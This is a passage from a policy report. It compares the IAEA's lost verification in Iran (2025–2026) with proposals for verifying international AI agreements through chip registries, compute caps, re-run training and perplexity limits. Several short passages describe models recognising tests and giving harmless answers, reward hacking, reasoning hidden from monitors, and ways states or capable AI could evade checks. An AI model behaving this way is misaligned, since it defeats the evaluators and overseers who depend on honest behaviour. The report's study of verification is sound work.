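| Must Iran stop all enrichment? | No | Yes |
| Is the safeguards agreement in force? | Yes | Yes |

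The E3 had never left the deal, so the objection that defeated the American snapback attempt in 2020 did not apply this time. Iran still told the IAEA that measures based on snapback were "null and void".

The agency's work under the JCPOA ended under either reading, because the Security Council's request to verify the deal had either expired, as Iran argued, or been replaced by the Council's older demands, as the E3 argued. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report on the safeguards agreement and on the six restored resolutions. The agency could not verify compliance with the resolutions' ban on enrichment without visiting the plants.

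The Board also asked for details of Iran's uranium stock, including its locations. Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was terminated. It had responded similarly to earlier Board resolutions, by reducing access or enriching more. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the situation.

Some inspections continued despite snapback and the end of the Cairo agreement. The day before the Board's resolution, the IAEA (2025) announced that its inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities. In October and November they carried out three inspections at Bushehr and seven at four facilities in Tehran. Of the 22 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared, 13 had escaped damage, and by 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited all of those except a power plant in early construction that held no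 nuclear material. They had not entered any of the eight facilities known to be damaged, or the new enrichment plant at Esfahan.

### From the Geneva talks to a second war

On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared uranium. Iran answered on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on their removal.

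Grossi held technical discussions with Araghchi in Geneva on 16 February and attended the indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. As in 2015, the governments negotiated the terms themselves. The IAEA expected further technical discussions in Vienna in the week beginning 2 March.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Its Board held a special session on the war on 2 March. The agency turned its attention to possible radiological emergencies (IAEA, 2026).

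In March the agency saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak. Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Some journalists later reported that there were no major strikes on nuclear sites in 2026. This discrepancy arises partly because a heavy water plant does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the new attacks did not fundamentally change the state of Iran's nuclear programme.

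### The Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum, a 14-point memorandum of understanding, in mid-June 2026. They declared an end to military operations and gave themselves 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate a final agreement that would also cover Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the memorandum did not itself block Iran's routes to a nuclear weapon, but it could have opened the way to verifiable limits.

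The IAEA was to resume inspections. On 24 June, Grossi said they would go ahead and that he was working on the practical arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Earlier that month, before the signing, he had offered to have the agency verify whatever the two governments agreed.

The memorandum soon broke down. Trump said on 7 July that it was "over", and an Iranian official later claimed that the United States had violated it within 48 hours. The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final agreement, as The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reports. Arab and Turkish media reported an extension, but the Iranian official denied that the two sides were discussing one. The two governments still disagreed about the nuclear programme and control of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the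 Persian Gulf. Inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites.

### The position in late 2026

After the memorandum lapsed, Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not inspect the damaged facilities until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections (state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)). In September Iran said it was "irrational" to expect normal safeguards under attack (PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)), but it still let inspectors into Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access and urged it to do so immediately (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

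The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report that the IAEA sent its members on 13 November. Iran had written that it could not discuss the return of inspectors while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also promised to resume full safeguards as soon as legal and actual conditions allowed. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said it could start again at short notice.

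The Board met the following week. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

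On 7 December Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the Supreme Leader had not authorised talks. He also said Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged installations, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

### What the IAEA could no longer verify

In its report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA listed what it could no longer establish. Some of these gaps date from the end of the JCPOA's monitoring in 2021, and others from the two rounds of attacks.

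| Subject | Last firm information | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount, form and location unknown |
| Centrifuges in the three working plants | More than 20,000 before the June 2025 strikes | Number and condition unknown |
| Centrifuge production | February 2021, with some later monitoring | Unknown |
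| Reprocessing | None at two Tehran facilities in late December 2025 | Unknown |
| Unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak | Last visit on 14 May 2025 | Condition unconfirmed |
| New enrichment plant at Esfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |

The 2026 war further reduced the IAEA's ability to verify Iran's nuclear activities. In February the agency could still rule out reprocessing at the Tehran facilities it had recently visited, but by June it could not. Its only access after 28 February was an inspection at Bushehr on 1–3 June.

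The 60% uranium is the most serious item. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have made any. If the whole 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, it contained

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of U-235

264.5 / 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The stock would yield enough weapons-grade uranium for about ten bombs, at 42 kg of feed each, allowing for the U-235 lost to waste. The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified is the agency's estimate of production since their last check, and is only a fifth of a significant quantity.

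Iran also had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, which may have contained more U-235 (up to 301 kg) than the 60% stock. But enriching it to weapons grade would take about 1,540 SWU per bomb, compared with 126 SWU starting from 60%. A government in a hurry would therefore use the 60% stock, which is also smaller and much easier to hide.

By December 2026, IAEA inspectors had gone almost eighteen months without seeing the uranium that could feed any hidden centrifuges. At the output assumed earlier, 240 hidden machines could process the entire stock of uranium enriched to 60% in about 13 months. There is no evidence that Iran is doing this.

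According to the Reuters article *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believed the new plant at Esfahan was in a network of tunnels there, although a senior diplomat said its location was unknown. Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels. If both beliefs are correct, Iran may have the uranium and an uninspected enrichment plant in one place. Iran says the plant was attacked, but the agency can't confirm this without knowing where it is.

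### What satellites could and could not replace

With inspectors gone, the agency relied on commercial satellite images and on intelligence from member states. The images were good for seeing damage to buildings. The agency used them to check, within two days, Iran's report of an attack on the heavy water plant, and to see that the damage at Bushehr was some distance from the reactor.

Satellite images were much less useful for judging what Iran was doing. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Esfahan tunnels, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. It told the Board that without access it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the work at the bombed plants. Vehicles outside a tunnel might be removing uranium, clearing rubble or bringing material to strengthen the entrance.

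The small size of the uranium containers makes the problem worse. Rauf writes that the 60% uranium would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. The best commercial satellites show details about 30 cm across, so a cylinder in the open would be hard to identify, and Iran would presumably move it in a covered vehicle. If there were exactly 16 cylinders with equal contents, each would hold about 28 kg of uranium, and two would hold more than enough for a bomb.

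If satellite images show that rubble has blocked a tunnel's only entrance since a known date, uranium inside has probably stayed there. This inference depends on knowing about every entrance and having images frequent enough to catch a short visit. Satellite images could not replace access, because they cannot measure an enrichment level, show the number on a cylinder or reveal how many centrifuges are in an underground hall. They did help the agency decide where to ask for access, as it did after seeing the traffic at Esfahan.

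### Whether inspections were too dangerous

Part of Iran's case is strong. The IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because of the danger and has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Rauf lists unexploded munitions and toxic, radioactive uranium compounds among the hazards at the bombed plants. Iran also argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

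Danger does not explain the pattern of Iran's refusals, because several of the IAEA's requests did not require anyone to enter a bombed building.

| IAEA request | Would inspectors enter a bombed plant? | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|
| Written report on the bombed plants and their uranium | No | None provided |
| Updated design information for those plants | No | None provided |
| Examination of the Esfahan plant's design, at an office in Tehran if necessary | No | Not allowed |
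| Inspection of undamaged facilities before 28 February 2026 | No | Allowed at 12 of 13 |
| Inspection at Bushehr in June and September 2026 | No, but the site had come under attack | Allowed |
| Inspection of the bombed enrichment plants | Yes | Not allowed |

Iran reported an attack on the Bushehr site on 27 April 2026, yet inspectors were working there five weeks later. In the eight months between the two rounds of attacks, inspectors visited undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the damaged ones.

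Eslami's demand for a wartime protocol has a similar weakness. The Cairo agreement set procedures for inspections after an armed attack, and Iran terminated it after ten weeks. Iran could reply that Cairo was meant for a period after the fighting and that Iran was at war again by August 2026. That might justify renegotiating some of the procedures, but it does not explain why Iran had sent no report under the original ones.

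### Whether the agency's work helped the attackers

Iran's other objection is that inspections could help its enemies choose targets. It told the Board's members in November 2026 that there was no solid guarantee that inspection data would not be used for further attacks, because the United States sits on the Board and would see the data. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

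This is a more serious objection than physical danger, and it might explain why Iran withheld even written reports. An attacker would want to know where the 60% uranium is, and the Board had asked Grossi to report its locations. The Board made the agency's February and June 2026 reports public within a week of their dates. Even if Iran trusted every inspector, it had reason to worry about such a report, because a member of the Board had just bombed the country.

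The claim that the agency's findings led to the war is weaker. Israel attacked the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, but a campaign of that size must have taken much longer than a day to prepare. The locations of Natanz and Fordow had been public for years. The Board had not accused Iran of building a weapon, and Grossi told it on 13 June 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. The agency had no control over whether governments used the finding to defend the attack politically.

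Iran and the agency could reduce the risk without giving up verification. Inspectors could report how much uranium they had measured but not where it was, or Iran could bring the cylinders to an agreed place for counting. Either arrangement would fit the agency's offer of gradual measures, but some risk would remain, because a convoy of cylinders might attract attention and Iran would have to trust the agency to keep its records secret. Iran knew those records might not stay secret, because it had obtained confidential IAEA documents itself.

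### Whether Iran could suspend its obligations

The IAEA has the better legal argument. The safeguards agreement is a treaty, both sides accept that it remains in force, and Iran has not withdrawn from the NPT. Grossi argued that the two sides could adapt how inspections worked to Iran's security concerns, but that Iran could not refuse inspections until other states stopped threatening it. If it could, any government in a long conflict could keep inspectors away from its uranium until the conflict ended.

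That gave the agency no means of enforcement. Its Board had already found Iran in non-compliance, and the governments that wanted UN sanctions restored considered them back in force. The United States and Israel had used force twice. Threatening more of these measures gave Iran little reason to open the plants, and Iran said it was keeping them closed because of the threat of force.

The Western charge of stonewalling fairly describes Iran's refusal to send reports, but it leaves out how the refusal began. In November the four governments complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, but one of them, the United States, had helped to start that period by bombing the plants. They also said that no "technical" reason prevented access, which avoided the question of security, since the United States was still at war with Iran. In a September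 statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they praised the agency's work as independent and impartial, but praise from a government at war with Iran was unlikely to persuade Iranians.

The attacks caused the initial loss of access, and Iran's decisions account for much of the loss that followed. The evidence for this is clearest in the eight months between the attacks, when the agency was ready to negotiate access and Iran would not submit a written report as a first step. After 28 February, the effects of the attacks and of Iran's decisions are harder to separate.

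### What a recount would involve

If Iran let the inspectors back, they could start from the agency's earlier records. Rauf notes that these date from late May and early June 2025 and cover the declared uranium, its enrichment levels and the tagged cylinders that held it. If the cylinders are intact, inspectors can check each tag, weigh the contents and take a sample. They are in a much better position to verify the uranium than the centrifuges.

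The difficulty would come from uranium that Iran said the bombing had destroyed. The amount still missing would be

M = S − R − L

where S is the stock before the strikes, R is what inspectors recover and measure, and L is what the strikes dispersed. The agency knows S to within a few kilograms and can measure R. For L it would have to rely on samples from contaminated rubble and on Iran's own account.

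Iran could present 300 kg of the 60% uranium and say that the other 140.9 kg had been lost in the bombing. If the true loss was 98.9 kg, Iran would still have 42 kg that it had not declared, enough for one bomb. An error equal to 10% of the original stock would be about 44 kg, slightly more than that. Rauf suggests that IAEA teams help Iran recover and sort the material, so that they could see the evidence before anyone cleared it away.

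## 2023 to 2026: what an inspectorate for AI could measure

If inspectors return to Iran's bombed plants, they will still be able to weigh a cylinder of uranium and measure its enrichment level. An agreement to limit AI would need quantities that inspectors could check just as reliably. Most published proposals concern the most capable models, called frontier models, which companies make in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning (RL), rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as its makers want. Both stages run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

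Researchers turned to nuclear inspection for guidance early on. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, while an earlier system focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted an IAEA framework to computing in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was what the developer said it was, and that nobody was doing large-scale computing in secret. A cheat would look for the weakest check, so one poor check could undo several good ones.

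An agreement could limit chips, the computing that goes into a model, or what the finished model can do. Chips are the easiest to count, but their number is the weakest indicator of how dangerous a model is.

### Chips and data centres

Under a limit on hardware, each state would declare the number, type and location of its AI chips and report every transfer. Inspectors could visit the data centres, count the chips and check serial numbers, much as the IAEA did with Iran's centrifuge rotors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests using customs records, visits to chip factories, monitoring of electricity use, and satellite images that show the heat from a data centre.

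Wasil and colleagues also listed ways to evade the remote methods. A state could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract less attention. It could buy chips through shell companies, make its own or use older ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that finding secret data centres looks difficult, and recommends tracking the chips instead.

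A registry could follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. This is feasible for new chips because few factories can make the most advanced ones. But the registry would begin after manufacturers had sold many chips, so it would have the same weakness as a count of Iranian centrifuges after a gap in monitoring. If a country had a million AI chips and its first inventory left out 3%, 30,000 chips would be outside the registry from the start.

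Counting chips requires no new technology, and Baker roughly calculates that inspecting them would directly cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. It is harder to establish what the chips were used for, because the same ones can train a model, answer customers' questions or do scientific work. At Natanz, a particle of uranium enriched above the declared level would have been evidence of what the centrifuges had done, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of its past calculations.

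A secret training run would also need fewer hidden facilities than a secret bomb. An AI developer needs chips, a building and electricity, and can copy the data and code. If each facility had a 30% chance of being discovered, the invented figure used earlier for Iranian sites, a developer hiding a chip supply and a data centre would have a 49% chance of keeping both secret. Iran would have had a 24% chance of hiding the four sites it needed.

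### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two AI safety laws, use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers have extra duties, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language article from 机器之心.

The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that. One run at the threshold then takes

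10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

| H100 chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 30,000 chips need a continuous 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone with access to the electricity records. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so these checks would cover runs well below the legal threshold.

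#### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this effect by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, then separating the gains from more computing from the gains from better software. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take the following amount after t years:

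C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

| Years later | Operations needed | H100 chips needed for a 96-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with 140 chips, few enough to fit in one room. To hold capability constant, governments would have to halve the cap about every four and a half months.

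Uranium enrichment has no equivalent problem. Centrifuges improve, as chips do, and Iran's IR-6 did about five times as much work as its oldest type. But making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium always takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU), because the figure depends on the concentrations of the isotopes. If it had fallen sixfold a year, it would have been only 25 SWU after three years, and the 5,060 old centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed at Natanz could have finished in about two days instead of more than a year. The JCPOA's negotiators could set limits for 10 or 15 years because the amount of work required would not change.

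The sixfold rate may not last. Researchers use large numbers of chips to test new algorithms, so a limit on all of a company's computing might slow the gains in efficiency, while a limit on single training runs would not restrict those experiments.

Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the 10^26 threshold is already becoming a less reliable way to identify frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

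backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post written the next day, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models could still leave out the strongest ones, such as Claude Fable. That is a fair reading, but a treaty that applied only above 10^26 operations would still have missed most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10^25. At a sixfold annual gain, that change would make up for about 15 months of progress.

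#### Checking what the chips did

Under a limit on training compute, a developer would declare each large job, including the model, data and code. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to test such a declaration. The chips could log their own activity, using security features that some already have. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and analysts could compare it with the declared job. Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much work the chips had done.

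Inspectors could also repeat parts of the training. The developer would save snapshots of the model's weights throughout the run, along with the data and code used between them. It would give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each snapshot when it was saved, so that any later change would be detectable. The inspectors would choose some stretches of training at random, run them again on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results with the snapshots.

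If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, a random check of 60 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one falsified stretch. With 1,000 stretches, the inspectors would have to repeat 6% of the training. With 100,000 shorter ones, they would have to repeat only 0.06%, but the developer would have to save a hundred times as many snapshots. Eighteen chips could repeat that 0.06% in the time that 30,000 took for the original run. Researchers still need better tests for data and code designed to fool such a check.

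Repeating a declared run gives no information about an undeclared one. For that, inspectors would need a balance like the one for nuclear material:

undeclared computing = capacity − declared computing − idle time

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for AI companies. Each company would log all its computing, classify it by whether it helped make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company could misclassify research or move it to computers outside the system. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

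An error of 6% is acceptable for judging whether a company has moved half its chips from research to serving customers, but much too large for ruling out a secret training run. A company with a million H100s has 365 million chip-days a year, and 6% of that is about 22 million, enough for seven runs of 10^26 operations. The IAEA has a similar difficulty at large nuclear plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material.

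Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to recognise, because the model generates large numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use by customers. An agreement would have to specify whether generating these answers counted towards the limit.

### Model capability

A limit on capability would come closest to what governments worry about. Developers would declare every model, including unreleased ones, and report its scores on agreed tests. Inspectors would then repeat the tests. Companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, but Baker and colleagues regard existing tests as limited. A dishonest developer could also keep a model secret, or recognise the inspectors' questions and make the model give harmless answers.

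Inspectors who tested only public products would miss the most capable models. Anthropic's figures include three models it had not released. The latest, from November 2026, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would let them test unreleased models.

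Better access would not solve every problem, because a model may behave differently during a test, whereas a uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present. Models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects that awareness to increase.

### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure of capability on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. For a text of N tokens, the model's loss is

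L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so the two numbers contain the same information. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to figures OpenAI published and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If these scores are losses in natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

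Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

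Perplexity has several advantages for an inspector. It is a single number, developers can measure it before RL begins, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. A perplexity limit would also reflect gains in pretraining efficiency, which a compute limit would not. Scoring a million tokens with a trillion-weight model would take only roughly the work that one H100 does in an hour and a half. Inspectors could choose the text after the developer had finished the model. They would still have to confirm that the pretrained model they received was the one the developer used, perhaps by repeating parts of the training.

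#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued against basing a limit on loss. The first objection is that loss ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports figures for several OpenAI models that show how much this matters.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
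| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models each had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the result holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would slow progress that much, especially if a limit pushed developers to put more effort into post-training.

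Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their scores look worse without weakening the final product, by changing how they end pretraining or by training the model on a somewhat different objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would do a company little commercial harm. Iran couldn't do the same with the gas in a pipe at Natanz, because an operator can't change the gamma rays that U-235 emits.

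The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier RL, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models that went through post-training together, those with larger pretrained models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. This is weak evidence because there are only four models, and the one with the best score was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretrained models are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this is happening.

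Companies' scores are also difficult to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but all the companies would need to use the same text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data also affect the scores, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

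Kaplan's first objection is convincing because data from both companies support it. But it applies mainly to a limit based on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed other measurements too. Kaplan would also keep loss as an early warning, alongside tests of finished models and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. They still disagree about how much importance to give loss.

Neither of them shows which score is dangerous. The IAEA's significant quantity is approximate, but it is based on known facts about what a bomb requires. The link between loss and capability is much less stable. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in its models' scores on the capability index.

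### Counterparts to the devices in Iran

Most of the tools the IAEA used in Iran have proposed counterparts for AI, but these counterparts are at very different stages of development.

| In Iran | Proposed for AI | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered inventory of centrifuge parts | Registry of AI chips | Inspectors could count chips now, but the first inventory would have gaps |
| Cameras on machines that made rotors | Inspections of chip factories, customs records | Mostly established methods |
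| Online enrichment monitor | Logs on the chips, network taps | Some chips have relevant security features; secure versions need more research |
| Accounting for uranium | Accounting for compute, with power meters | Technical problems unsolved |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | Re-running parts of training | Vulnerable to faked data and code |
| Tips from intelligence agencies | Intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews with staff | Available, but effectiveness unclear |

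The methods that are ready either count objects or rely on people. Whistleblowers could report a secret project without any new equipment, but a government could make this less likely by involving only a few loyal staff. Methods for finding out what chips are computing are the least mature. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

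The IAEA had a head start in Iran because work on the online enrichment monitor had begun before the JCPOA. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need similar preparation. Baker recommended in 2023 that states first build a limited system and expand it later, as they had done with nuclear inspections.

Trust in the equipment would be harder to establish. At Natanz the IAEA used its own monitor to measure Iran's gas. If AI chips logged their own activity, the inspected equipment would also be the measuring instrument, and a company from one of the rival states might have made it. The other state could suspect that the chips contained a hidden way to spy on it or shut them down. External devices would avoid part of this problem, though both sides would need to examine them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that highly capable AI could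 help a state defeat the checks.

### What inspectors would learn

An inspector who measures uranium enriched to 60% cannot copy it, but an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them, because they are data. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Stolen uranium shows up as a shortage in the accounts, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so no shortage appears.

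This makes repeating a training run especially sensitive, since the computers doing it need the weights, the training data and the code. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters of computers that both sides could physically secure. The developer's files would go in, and only a result, such as whether the snapshots matched, would come out. The developer would have to be sure that the cluster could not leak the files, and the inspectors would have to be sure that it could not produce a false match. Nobody has yet tested such a system between rival states.

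Less intrusive devices provide less evidence. A power meter reveals little about a model, but it can miss small jobs whose power use falls within its margin of error. A network tap could detect much more, but it would handle some of the developer's most valuable information. Even a single score can be sensitive. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

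Military computing also makes it harder to get states to disclose where their data centres are. Baker was fairly optimistic about such disclosure, because nearly all states had disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union had even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Since then, Iran has argued that inspection data could help its enemies choose targets, and other states may now take that risk more seriously.

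Besides a location, detailed logs might reveal which military unit was using a model, how often, and for what. Dean and Larsen's proposal would leave out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid storing their data, which protects those customers but gives the auditor less to check. Armed forces would probably demand at least as much protection.

An agreement that exempted military data centres would leave an obvious place to train a forbidden model. Inspectors could instead count the chips and measure the electricity used at such a site without seeing any data. That would limit how much secret training could happen there, but the limit might be high. A site with 30,000 H100s could complete nearly four training runs of 10^26 operations each in a year.

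## 2023 to 2026: whether rival AI powers could delegate verification

An AI agreement would need people to visit data centres and read the instruments, and governments would have to decide who those people worked for. A common suggestion is an international agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders proposed one in May 2023 to inspect projects aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the call at a 2026 summit in New Delhi (Kalak 2026, *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*). Supporters disagree about what the agency should be able to do.

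### Proposals for an agency

In the narrowest version, inspectors would give warning without enforcing a limit. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computing. A run would be legal as long as its developer declared it and allowed monitoring. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed jointly by the two states would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask for access if it suspected a violation. Daley offers this as a test case, not a finished design, because a real agreement would also have to include the other states that host chips.

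*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, a June 2025 essay by Brundage, describes an agency that would know where the largest data centres are, check that nobody removes chips or smuggles out model weights, and audit AI systems against basic safety and security standards. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects computing to be easier to track than nuclear technology because its production depends on so few companies. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them.

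*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes creating a new organisation instead of giving the IAEA more work. The new body would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. Its inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked abnormal or a member state asked. States could also borrow the IAEA's methods without copying its structure. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of those methods separately for use on AI.

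Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed the most ambitious idea, an "island." Governments would ban superintelligence research outside one secure international laboratory, as Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden projects everywhere else.

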